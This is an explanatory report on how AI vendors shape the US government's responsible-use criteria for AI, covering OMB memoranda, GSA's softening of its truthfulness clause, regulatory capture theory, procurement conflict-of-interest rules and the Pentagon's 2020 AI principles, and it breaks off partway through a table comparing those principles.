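# How AI vendors shape the government definitions of responsible use they are held to

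## What are the government's rules for responsible AI use, and who writes them?

Government agencies use artificial intelligence to summarise documents, screen job applicants, answer questions from the public and plan military operations. They buy much of it from vendors, which are companies that sell AI models, or systems built on them, to a government directly or through another contractor. Agencies judge these products by responsible-use criteria, which are the principles, standards, contract terms and tests that determine whether the AI is acceptable and whether officials are using it properly.

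AI vendors help write many of the government's criteria for responsible AI use, which gives them influence over rules they will later have to meet. This is neither secret nor unusual, since governments have long consulted industry about the things they buy. Vendors' influence varies because the United States defines responsible AI for government in several documents, which have different authors and different legal force.

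### From statute to acceptance test

The top-level rules for civilian agencies' use of AI are two statutes, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. Both mainly direct the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, to write guidance for agencies, which is why so much of the policy takes the form of OMB memoranda. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article, introduced the term "intermediate instruments" for such documents, which turn high-level principles into structures and procedures that officials can act on.

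The purchasing documents come further down. A solicitation is the agency's invitation to bid, and a contracting officer is the official who can sign contracts for the government. An acceptance test is the check a product must pass before the agency accepts it or continues using it.

| Layer | Who drafts it | Whom it binds | Where outsiders can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress | Here, mainly agencies | Lobbying, testimony at hearings |
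| Presidential order | White House | Agencies | Informal contact; no required comment period |
| OMB memorandum | OMB, with other officials | Agencies | Informal contact, or a request for comments if OMB chooses to issue one |
| Agency directive | The agency's policy or procurement office | That agency's staff | Advisory boards, informal contact |
| Technical framework | Usually the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with outside contributors | Nobody, until a rule or contract cites it | Comments, workshops, standards committees |
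| Solicitation | Contracting officer and programme staff | Companies that bid | Market research, product demonstrations, bidders' questions |
| Contract clause | The agency's procurement lawyers and staff | The vendor that signs | Comments on published drafts, negotiation |
| Acceptance test | The agency, sometimes the vendor | The vendor, where the contract attaches consequences | Supplying benchmarks, tools or results |

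Every rule that ranks above the solicitation puts duties on officials. A vendor has no obligation to the government under an OMB memorandum until someone writes the requirement into a contract, and members of the public cannot sue to enforce the memorandum. The wording of a contract clause therefore matters much more than its low rank suggests, though few people outside procurement law ever read it.

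The duties in a government contract can also extend to companies that did not sign it. The prime contractor, which deals directly with the government, may have to include the same duties in its agreements with subcontractors. This requirement, called a flowdown, matters for AI because the prime contractor is often a reseller or integrator rather than the model's developer.

Outsiders get their clearest formal chance to influence the rules when an agency changes its procurement regulations, since that normally involves a public comment period. An agency can act sooner through a class deviation, an authorised departure from its regulations for a whole class of contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing programmes for much of the government, has used deviations heavily in rewriting its rulebook. GSA (2026) instructs staff to follow the deviation text instead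 of the codified regulation, and allows a deviation to add language that a presidential order or OMB memorandum requires. White House wording can therefore enter a contract before any formal rulemaking. GSA may still ask for comments first. It did so in June 2026 on a draft AI clause, leaving open whether a deviation or a rulemaking would follow.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government-wide rulebook, also has gaps. It had no rule on how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids as of October, when Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reported that industry and legal experts were pressing for one.

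### The civilian rules now in force

The general rules date from 3 April 2025, when OMB issued two memoranda and withdrew the Biden administration's versions. The first, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, covers agencies' own use of AI, whether they buy it or build it themselves. Much of it aims to speed up adoption. Agencies must remove needless procedure, publish an AI strategy and appoint a chief AI officer to promote the use of AI.

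The stricter requirements apply only to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects, including those on privacy and civil rights. The agency must stop using a system that cannot meet the minimum practices. But the chief AI officer can exempt a small pilot, or waive a requirement in writing on the ground that meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days and, where the law allows, publish a summary with its reasons.

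Whether AI needs extra risk management depends largely on whether it is a "principal basis" for an important decision. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside this category. OPM's reading required no amendment to OMB's memorandum M-25-21, which already allows that AI may contribute to an important decision without being a principal basis for it.

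The second April memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers how agencies buy AI. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025 and to later extensions of older contracts. An agency must assemble a team with the relevant expertise, judge early on whether the use is likely to be high-impact, and test the products offered as far as practicable. The contract must bar the vendor from training its commercial models on non-public agency data without consent. It must also guard against lock-in, where switching suppliers becomes too expensive. The memorandum does not cover ordinary commercial software with some AI inside, such as a word processor that corrects spelling.

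When an agency runs an independent evaluation, M-25-22 requires it to use data that it has defined itself, and the vendor should not have access to those data. A vendor that has seen the test data can train its model to do well on them. But OMB also lets agencies leave the testing to the vendor "when most appropriate", provided that they monitor it closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

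The third set of rules began with the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a presidential order issued on 23 July. It sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not slant answers towards ideological dogmas, and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in its images.

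OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, followed the order on 11 December 2025 and explains how agencies are to carry it out. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement procedures. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise, and it was still in effect in October 2026, when the Pentagon issued templates for applying it. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's principal director for contracting policy, told acquisition leaders that compliance was mandatory.

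All three OMB memoranda exempt national security systems, a legal category that covers intelligence and weapons systems but not routine office software. M-26-04 would normally apply to a chatbot that answers questions about military payroll but not to a targeting system, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the memo's principles to exempt systems where practicable. The exempt systems follow separate policies, including a directive on autonomy in weapons and, more recently, a January 2026 Pentagon AI strategy and a presidential memorandum known as NSPM-11.

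### What happened to "shall be truthful"

The truth-seeking principle shows how much a requirement can change as it passes down from the White House. Under the July 2025 order, LLMs "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information", but the duty falls on agency heads, who may "procure only those LLMs developed in accordance with" the principles. Taken literally, the truthfulness standard would be very hard to meet, since every LLM on the market sometimes states falsehoods with confidence. The White House evidently expected this problem, because the same order instructs OMB to account for technical limitations, avoid over-prescription and "afford latitude for vendors".

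In M-26-04 the duty becomes one of collecting documents. An agency must obtain enough information from the vendor to determine whether the model complies, and OMB sets a minimum of four items to request:

- the vendor's usage policy, which states what customers may not do with the AI;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises things like training, known risks and test scores;
- guides and tutorials for users;
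- a channel through which users can report bad outputs, for which a general inbox will do.

An agency could gather all four items without asking the model any factual questions. M-25-22's general duty to test still applies, but M-26-04 adds no government test of truthfulness. Agencies that want more may ask what the vendor did to improve factual accuracy, how it instructed the model to respond when sources conflict, and how the model scored on the vendor's own evaluations. Hickok (2026) criticised M-26-04 for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies must modify only "to the extent practicable". However, established developers already publish most of these documents, so a small agency can manage the request, and a federal test of truth would require an official to rule on disputed facts.

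Vendors take on this duty only through their contracts. GSA's first draft of its AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), kept the order's language almost word for word but required contractors only to make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance. The June draft dropped that qualifier and required contractors to ensure compliance, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). In August, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the "unbiased AI principles".

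The version that GSA then issued as a class deviation, with an effective date of 19 October 2026, has a softer duty. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, quotes it: when designing, training and configuring the model, the contractor has to make "reasonable efforts" to have it answer factual prompts and put accuracy first. The word "truthful" has dropped out of the sentence. The contractor now owes care in how it builds and sets up the model, and a wrong answer is not in itself a breach. (The sentence goes on to say that the contractor "must acknowledge uncertainty", apparently with no qualifier at all, which may just be loose drafting.)

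Under the October clause, the government may run automated assessments of the model for "bias, truthfulness, safety" and any other factor it chooses, and it may suspend use at any time. GSA's March draft also let the agency withhold its benchmarks from the contractor, and Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026) warned clients to expect unannounced tests. In practice, "truthful" will probably mean whatever the agency's benchmark measures, so much depends on who builds it.

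It is hard to tell from the wording alone whether GSA was accommodating the vendors or the limits of the technology. The order had called for latitude from the start, and no developer could honestly guarantee a model that never errs. Other agencies may settle on different terms. Harper notes that the Pentagon's templates let each component tailor the language to the purchase, so the same principle could impose different duties in different contracts.

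The neutrality principle went through similar edits. The order gave "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) as its example of an ideological dogma. OMB left the example out when it restated the principle, and GSA put it back in its March draft and removed it in its June draft, as Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) records.

### Where vendors come in, and why agencies ask them

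Vendors take part in this process in five main ways. Their executives sit on advisory boards, including federal advisory committees, which by law must have balanced membership and be largely open to the public. Their lawyers and policy staff comment on draft rules and clauses. Their engineers work in the standards bodies whose documents contracts later cite, much as GSA's March draft cited NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for the documentation that vendors must supply. Vendors also help design the tests by building benchmarks and evaluation tools or running evaluations themselves. Finally, they negotiate terms with individual agencies, including how far their own usage policies apply.

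Agencies let vendors help shape the rules largely because vendors hold the technical knowledge. A developer knows what its model learned from, what standing instructions the model receives, and how it performed in internal tests. In M-26-04, OMB tells agencies to expect less information the further they buy from the original developer, and it concedes that a purchase through a reseller depends on "the willingness of the actual AI developer to collaborate". Both the order and M-26-04 also steer agencies away, where practicable, from requiring disclosure of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

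Agencies also have few specialists who could check what they hear. M-25-21 strongly encourages them to recruit and keep technical staff, and OMB advises them to look for people who have designed, deployed and scaled AI systems. Many of those people will have done that work at a vendor. In public, officials blame slow adoption more on procedure than on a lack of expertise. When the White House (2025) announced the April memoranda, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer attributed a widening gap in AI adoption largely to "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

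Agencies' dependence on vendors is clearest in testing. An agency must test a high-impact system before deployment even if it cannot see the system's code, model or data. In that case, OMB's M-25-21 suggests that the agency either query the system and observe the answers, or give its evaluation data to the vendor and get the results back. But M-25-22, issued the same day, says vendors should not have access to the data agencies use for independent evaluations.

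## What counts as capture, and how could one tell it from useful advice?

A vendor's advice on a clause or a test may give an agency a better criterion than its own staff could have written, but it may also give the agency one that the vendor finds easy to meet. The bad outcome is usually called capture, which means that a regulated industry steadily bends public rules away from the public interest and towards its own interests. People often use the word for any rule that a company likes. The scholars who developed the idea disagree about what would prove capture, and their disagreement matters for judging AI procurement.

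### From Stigler's theory to a burden of proof

The economist George Stigler started the modern theory of capture with *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), where he argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". (The article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.) Stigler reasoned that an industry with political influence would want to use the government's power to forbid and compel, which no company has. It would usually prefer a restriction on rivals to a cash subsidy, because newcomers could claim a share of the cash.

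One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines and had not admitted a new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. Another was the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. Stigler found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Those factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

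The theory implies that a vendor can gain from a strict criterion as well as from a lax one, so anyone who looks only for weakened rules would miss some of the ways vendors gain. Suppose a contract clause required an expensive outside audit before every bid. A large developer could spread the cost over many contracts, while a start-up might not bid at all.

Stigler's method, however, has a serious weakness because it infers a rule's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this makes capture far too easy to find. They cite the economist Roger Noll, who observed that practically every public policy moves money from some people to others, so a search for winners will nearly always succeed. An industry may benefit from a rule by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or because a rule that serves the public well also suits the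 companies. For instance, AI vendors might welcome a single federal format for model documentation because they would no longer have to fill in a different form for each agency. Agency staff would also benefit because they could compare products more easily.

Carpenter and Moss therefore want anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

- an account of the public interest that is definite enough for someone else to prove it wrong;
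- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- intentional action by the industry that was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss accept that such strict standards will miss some real capture, but they think false diagnoses are much more common. The older literature often cites an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to grow more inclined with age to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since, although it shows only what one interested lawyer predicted. Carpenter and Moss think airline licensing, Stigler's own example, comes closest of the American cases to meeting all three standards, but even there they find proof of the industry's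 role elusive.

GSA's softening of its truthfulness clause shows how hard the standards are to meet. The public interest is easy to describe here, since officials and citizens should not act on false answers. But the stricter wording might also have harmed the public by driving away careful bidders and leaving the reckless ones, so it is debatable whether softening it went against the public interest. The vendors' earlier objections show that they acted, but not that they caused the change.

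Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under "weak" capture, industry influence reduces a rule's benefits, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Under "strong" capture, the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one. They call it "corrosive capture" when companies get rules loosened or enforcement relaxed, which is easy to miss in Stigler's account of industries seeking protection from rivals. If the missing evidence about GSA's clause turned up, the case would count as corrosive capture, probably of the weak kind.

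### Influence without a plan

Officials can lose control of a rule even when nobody sets out to take it from them. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how this happens when US agencies write regulations, using the Environmental Protection Agency's pollution rules as the main example. The law requires an agency to consider all the comments it receives but does not limit how much anyone may send. Appeals courts cap the length of briefs, which forces lawyers to pick their best arguments. Wagner calls the lack of such limits "filter failure".

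Companies with technical and legal staff then have a strong incentive to send the agency all the information they have. As the record grows, groups that represent the wider public run short of time, money and expertise. They also find it harder to explain to donors why a dispute over technical details matters, and some drop out partway through. The agency is left with a record and threats of lawsuits that come mostly from the companies. Wagner suggests that this pressure probably affects some of the officials' choices, not that they give in on every point.

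Information capture of this kind can happen even when officials are determined to resist it, and even when the dominant companies are not trying to manipulate anybody. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, the unintended version would not count as capture because the industry did not mean to bend the rule, although the lack of intent would leave the public no better off.

Agencies buying AI often have too little information rather than too much. Wagner's account allows for this, since it treats secrecy as another way of raising other people's costs. An agency with no test data of its own cannot know which unfavourable results a vendor left out of its model card, even if everything in the card is accurate.

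*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) examines how regulators form their beliefs. Before the 2008 crisis, US financial regulators repeatedly sided with banks on contested questions, and Kwak doubted that bribes or hopes of a better job could fully explain this. The chapter proposes three further influences. Regulators may trust people they see as members of their own group, defer to people of higher status, and listen more readily to people in their social circle.

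The evidence for these tendencies comes largely from experiments. Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than outsiders, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. In another study, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz results but in effect at random, and other players offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Kwak's evidence from actual regulation is more anecdotal. During a 2010 visit to a large financial institution, an executive there mistook an employee of a bank regulator for a member of the team setting up the new consumer protection bureau. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

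Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody can prove that cultural capture decided the outcome, because the beliefs involved usually also have respectable arguments behind them. The same difficulty arises in AI procurement, where an official who used to work for a vendor may find a former colleague's explanation of a benchmark more convincing than a civil rights group's complaint about it, and the colleague may be right. Their shared background is a good reason to get a second opinion, but it is only weak evidence that the official decided wrongly.

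### What studies of AI policy have counted

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence on AI policy in the United States. They asked which outcomes would amount to capture, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that stress some goals at the expense of others.

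Of the 17 experts interviewed, 15 named agenda-setting, or steering which issues policymakers take up, making it the most frequently mentioned channel of influence. Advocacy was named by 13, academic capture by 10, information management by 9, and cultural capture through status and media capture by 7 each. These counts don't show how often companies use a channel or whether it works, and a different group of 17 might have produced a different order. The interviews also concerned AI regulation in general, whereas contract terms reach a vendor through purchasing officials and lawyers who may never deal with the policy experts.

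In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture from published literature and media reports. They then searched for these patterns in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common kinds were "narrative capture", typically the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

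The list of patterns helps show where to look for capture, but the count of 249 is harder to interpret because Birhane and colleagues define capture more broadly than Carpenter and Moss do. A company that breaks a privacy law has not changed the law by doing so, and an executive who complains about red tape may persuade no one. News coverage also favours public statements, open disputes and summits over procurement notices and lawyers' edits to draft contracts.

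Both studies found that influence over the terms of debate was prominent. Their methods have little in common, so this agreement is some reason to take that influence seriously. Neither method can trace a particular requirement from its first draft to the signed contract. Doing so requires the successive drafts, the comments or meeting records, and ideally an official's explanation of each change.

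### Safety work and the charge of capture

Companies can also resist outside rules by pointing to their own safety work. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a paper about public comments, cites a 2025 conference paper on this subject, Yew and Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI: How "AI Safety" is Leveraged Against Regulatory Oversight*. In procurement, a vendor might publish its own evaluations and safety policies, which a busy contracting office might accept as evidence of compliance. If someone then proposed a government test, the vendor could object that it would duplicate work already done.

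The objection could be sound, since the vendor's evaluations may be better than any the agency could commission. But the vendor chose what to measure and can later change what it measures. Agencies that ask only for the minimum documents under M-26-04 are fairly exposed to this problem.

Opponents of regulation also use the idea of capture. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, names it among the dangers of making special laws for new technology. Dickinson argues that if the largest technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to restrain them, lawmakers should rely mostly on general law, such as contract, fraud and liability for harm. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a related case against a central government regulator for AI. It notes that capture need not involve corruption, and that AI threatens the income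 of other established groups, from lawyers to media companies, who would presumably have reason to pressure such a regulator.

These are serious arguments, and the history of airline licensing partly supports them. But Carpenter and Moss had already noticed how often people who allege capture then demand that the government abandon a rule rather than repair it. A weakly captured rule may still be worth keeping. An industry can also obtain deregulation for its own benefit, in which case scrapping the rule would complete the capture.

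The case for having no rule is weaker still when the government is the customer. If an agency buys a chatbot without writing its own terms, the vendor's standard terms and product description will apply, and general contract law will enforce whatever they promise. A critic who wants a clause deleted because vendors influenced it therefore needs the same evidence as one who wants it tightened.

### Biased ground rules in procurement law

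US procurement law addresses a much narrower problem than capture, but it has an advantage over the academic theories because officials need not prove intent. An organizational conflict of interest arises when a contractor's other work or interests may bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage. Lawyers usually distinguish three kinds. A contractor has impaired objectivity if, for example, it evaluates its own product. It has unequal access to information if the government has shown it something that other bidders cannot see. Biased ground rules arise when a company helps write the requirements for a contract it could then win.

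The classification comes from case law. In a proposed rule on conflicts in defence purchasing, DoD traced it to *Aetna Government Health Plans*, a July 1995 decision by the Government Accountability Office, which hears complaints from disappointed bidders. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Organizational and Consultant Conflicts of Interest* (2026), which contracting officers follow, is written in an older style and does not contain the phrase "biased ground rules", but two of its restrictions cover many of the same conflicts.

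Under one rule, a contractor that writes the complete specifications for an existing type of product, for use in a competitive purchase, may not supply that product for a reasonable period, which must last at least as long as the first production contract. The other rule covers work statements, which describe the system or services an agency wants. A contractor that helps prepare a work statement, or provides material leading "directly, predictably, and without delay" to one, may not supply the system or services unless it is the only source, it took part in developing and designing the system, or more than one contractor helped with the work statement.

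In the regulation's example, Company A wins a contract to prepare data system specifications and performance criteria for a later purchase of computer hardware. The agency should exclude Company A from the first hardware purchase that follows. By the same logic, if an agency paid an AI vendor to set the accuracy and bias thresholds for a benefits chatbot, the vendor normally could not then sell it the chatbot. Under a separate provision, an agency may not hire a company to evaluate its own bid, or a competitor's, without safeguards for objectivity.

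Contracting officers must look for such conflicts early and "avoid, neutralize, or mitigate" significant ones before they award the contract. The usual remedy is to restrict the company's future bids until a fixed date or a defined event. If a conflict is discovered late and cannot be resolved, the officer can withhold the award after giving the company a chance to respond. The head of the agency, or a senior delegate, can also waive the rules in writing after finding that applying them in that case would not serve the government's interest.

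The Federal Register's *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition* (2025), a rule proposed that January in response to a 2022 statute, gives a fuller definition. Biased ground rules exist where a company, while performing one government contract, has or may have "materially influenced" the requirements, evaluation criteria or selection procedures for another. The stated concern is that the company could skew the competition in its own favour, "whether intentionally or not". Contracting officers would need hard facts rather than suspicion, and the ordinary advantage of having worked for the government before would not count as unfair. The proposal would also exempt purchases of commercial products, which could be a large gap for AI, depending on how much of it agencies buy off the shelf.

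The proposal would have moved the conflict rules from Part 9 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, on contractors' qualifications, to Part 3, on business ethics. A wider rewrite of the regulation then began in 2025, but the new Part 3 does not make the change, and the council in charge of the regulation has said only that it plans to issue a policy later, according to Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*. The FAR Overhaul's *Contractor Qualifications*, the rewritten Part 9, keeps a subpart on organizational conflicts, including a section on specifications and work statements.

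Formal rulemaking on the overhaul started on 23 June 2026 with a batch of proposed rules. Part 9 is not among the parts listed in Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026). Two more packages will cover the rest of the regulation, according to the White House's *OMB Advances Revolutionary FAR Overhaul with Formal Publication of Regulatory Changes* (2026). So in mid-2026 the regulation still contained the older restrictions, without the clearer definition. This was the second time the agencies had failed to finish such an update promptly. They proposed the first in 2011 and withdrew it ten years later.

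Most ways vendors influence responsible-use criteria fall outside these rules, whichever wording applies. A company is not performing a government contract when it comments on a draft clause or when its chief executive sits on an advisory board. Such advice usually concerns a general principle or a clause for many purchases, and it seldom leads "directly, predictably, and without delay" to the work statement for a single purchase.

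Even advice on a specific purchase may be exempt if enough companies take part. The regulation lets contractors act as industry representatives and help an agency refine its specifications, as long as government officials supervise and control the work. In its example, two toolmakers do this for a trade institute, and both can still supply the item.

The idea behind this exemption is sensible, since rivals who help to write a specification each have a reason to object when another tries to tilt it. This works well against favouritism towards one company, but does very little when all the companies want the same thing. If every AI vendor would prefer a softer duty of truthfulness, inviting ten of them instead of one adds no balance. Conflict-of-interest law, which protects bidders from each other, therefore protects the public only against biases on which the bidders disagree.

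### Four questions and a worked example

Taken together, the theories and the procurement rules suggest four questions to put to any case in which a vendor has helped to shape a responsible-use criterion:

1. Will the government judge or pay the vendor under the criterion?
2. Does the vendor's change keep the criterion's purpose, or does it weaken that purpose or shut out rivals?
3. Did informed people with no stake in the outcome agree with the change?
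4. Can someone other than the vendor check compliance afterwards?

A vendor will nearly always have a stake in a change, so having one shows only that the change deserves a close look. It is much easier to judge whether a change keeps the purpose of a criterion if the agency wrote that purpose down beforehand. Informed people with no stake may be hard to find, especially if the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues about academic capture were right. The possibility of a later check limits the damage from advice that turns out to be bad, whatever the reason.

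Consider an invented contract for an AI system that answers questions about public benefits. The agency's draft demands an error rate below 2% for every user group, such as speakers of each language. The vendor proposes a rate below 2% on average. Testing shows the following results:

| User group | Share of users | Error rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 90% | 1% | 0.9 percentage points |
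| Smaller group | 10% | 8% | 0.8 percentage points |
| All users | 100% | 1.7% | 1.7 percentage points |

The system passes under the vendor's wording but fails under the agency's, because the smaller group's error rate is four times the limit. If the system answers 100,000 questions, split between the groups in proportion to their size, it will make 900 errors for the larger group and 800 for the smaller one, so a tenth of the users will receive nearly half of the wrong answers.

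The smaller a group is, the less the average protects it. If the larger group's error rate were 1%, the system would still pass with an error rate just under 11% for the remaining tenth of users. If the smaller group made up only 1% of users, the system could give them a wrong answer every time and still pass, with an average error rate of 1.99%.

The vendor might have a respectable reason for its proposal, even though it has an obvious stake and the new wording abandons the old one's purpose, which was to protect each group. Suppose the agency has only 50 test questions for one of the smaller languages. A single mistake is then a 2% error rate, which is a failure. A good system, with a true error rate of 1%, would make at least one mistake about 40% of the time. The agency's original wording would thus reject many systems that deserve to pass, more or less at random, and the vendor may be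 the first to notice.

A statistician with no stake in the contract could confirm the problem and suggest a better remedy than averaging. The agency could keep the limit for every group and require at least 1,000 test questions for each. A system with a true error rate of 1% would then fail in a given group about once in 300 attempts, while one with a true rate of 8% would almost certainly fail. The extra questions would cost money, particularly in languages with few qualified translators, so the agency might reasonably use fewer and accept a somewhat higher risk of rejecting a good system.

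The agency should also require separate results for each group, whichever limit it adopts. If the vendor reports only the 1.7%, an inspector who reads the file a year later won't be able to discover the 8%.

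## What have company executives on advisory boards put into defence AI doctrine?

The Pentagon's best-known statement on responsible AI is a set of five principles it adopted in February 2020. An advisory board drafted the first version while its chairman was also advising Google's parent company. Both versions are public, so readers can compare the board's proposal with what officials accepted. Much less is public about other cases in which executives have advised on defence AI, partly because the law on advisory committees lets committees do much of their work in private.

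### How a federal advisory committee works

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally applies when an agency sets up a group of outsiders to give it collective advice. The agency must file a charter, announce meetings in advance, usually open them to the public, and have a federal official attend. The membership must be "fairly balanced" in its points of view, but the Act doesn't define balance, which leaves the agency wide discretion.

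The Pentagon's Science, Technology and Innovation Board replaced two older bodies in early 2026, including the Defense Innovation Board, which had drafted the AI principles. Under the new board's *Charter* (2026), the Secretary or Deputy Secretary appoints up to 40 members for terms of one to four years. They receive travel costs but no pay. They work only on questions senior officials put to them in writing and may not advise on individual purchases.

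The balance rule places few limits on whom the Pentagon can choose. Under the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board's *Membership Balance Plan* (2026), the board's staff and senior career and political officials supply the first list of candidates. The under secretary for research then reviews the list with the Pentagon's White House liaison. The plan calls for a variety of "background, experience, and thought" but reserves no places for academics, civil society or anyone else, and the entry under "Other Balance Factors" is "N/A". It also states that each member "does not represent any particular point of view". An AI company executive therefore counts as an individual expert, not an industry representative, which makes it rather hard to check whether the board's viewpoints are balanced.

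Most outside members serve as special government employees, a status for people who work for the government for no more than 130 days a year. The DoD Standards of Conduct Office's *An Ethics Guide for Special Government Employees, Including Consultants and Experts* (2024) explains the ethics rules that apply to them. A criminal statute forbids members to take part in a "particular matter" that affects their own finances or those of a spouse or employer. For example, someone who works for the maker of a weapon must leave a discussion about whether to keep buying it. Nearly all members must disclose their financial interests to ethics officials, on forms the public cannot see. The Pentagon can waive the conflict rule for an individual, but the guide describes such waivers as "rarely granted".

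These restrictions mostly don't apply to general principles. A broad policy that affects many different interests is not normally a "particular matter". Even when a matter concerns a single industry, federal ethics regulations let a committee member with an outside job take part, as long as the matter affects the member's employer only as one of a class. (This exemption does not cover shares in the employer, which have their own limits.) An executive might thus have to leave the room while the committee discusses one company's model but could stay for a discussion of the standards that every model must meet, even though those standards could easily matter more to the executive's company.

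The open-meeting rule also has a gap, because a subcommittee or task force can usually meet in private if it reports to the main committee, which is supposed to debate its findings in public. Under the charter of the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board (STIB), a subcommittee may not report directly to the Pentagon, and it may have to follow the open-meeting rules if it contains a majority of the board. But much of the work happens in these smaller groups. According to the board's website, studies typically last a year, with several days of fact-finding and deliberation each month, before the full board votes. By then, the group has probably made most of the choices about what to leave out.

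### Who wrote the 2019 draft

The Pentagon created the Defense Innovation Board in 2016 to bring in ideas from business. Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, traces the work on AI principles to a request from the Secretary of Defense in 2018. That year, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. According to Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019), the principles were intended to reassure the public. They might also reassure companies' engineers.

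Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, chaired the board while serving as a technical adviser to Alphabet, Google's parent. Other members included Milo Medin, a Google vice president, and Reid Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board of directors. The Department of Defense's *Amended Charter* (2016) classed them as special government employees, so conflict-of-interest rules covered them. Technology executives did not write the principles alone, because the board also had academics and former officials. Michael McQuade, vice president for research at Carnegie Mellon University, took a leading part in the AI project, and Heather Roff, an ethicist who advised the board, was among the main drafters.

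The Defense Innovation Board consulted fairly widely. Its *AI Principles* describes a 15-month study with two public listening sessions at universities and three expert roundtables. Participants included human rights lawyers, arms control activists, retired generals and technology entrepreneurs. The board considered input from more than 100 experts and almost 200 pages of public comments. It also held a classified session to look for weaknesses and an exercise to test the principles in realistic scenarios. The board, which then had 16 members, approved the text at a public meeting on 31 October 2019, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles*.

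The board published the names of participants who agreed to be listed. The list doesn't show who proposed or removed particular sentences, and some of the deliberation was private. The public evidence therefore supports claims about what the board contributed as a whole, but not about how Schmidt or any other executive influenced the wording.

### What the Pentagon changed

The Pentagon adopted the principles on 24 February 2020. Its announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, keeps all five of the board's headings but rewrites the text under each one.

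| Principle | The board's proposal | The adopted version |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" should exercise appropriate judgment and remain responsible for development, deployment, use and outcomes | "DoD personnel" will exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for development, deployment and use |
| Equitable | The Pentagon should "avoid unintended bias" that would inadvertently harm people | The Pentagon will "minimize unintended bias" |
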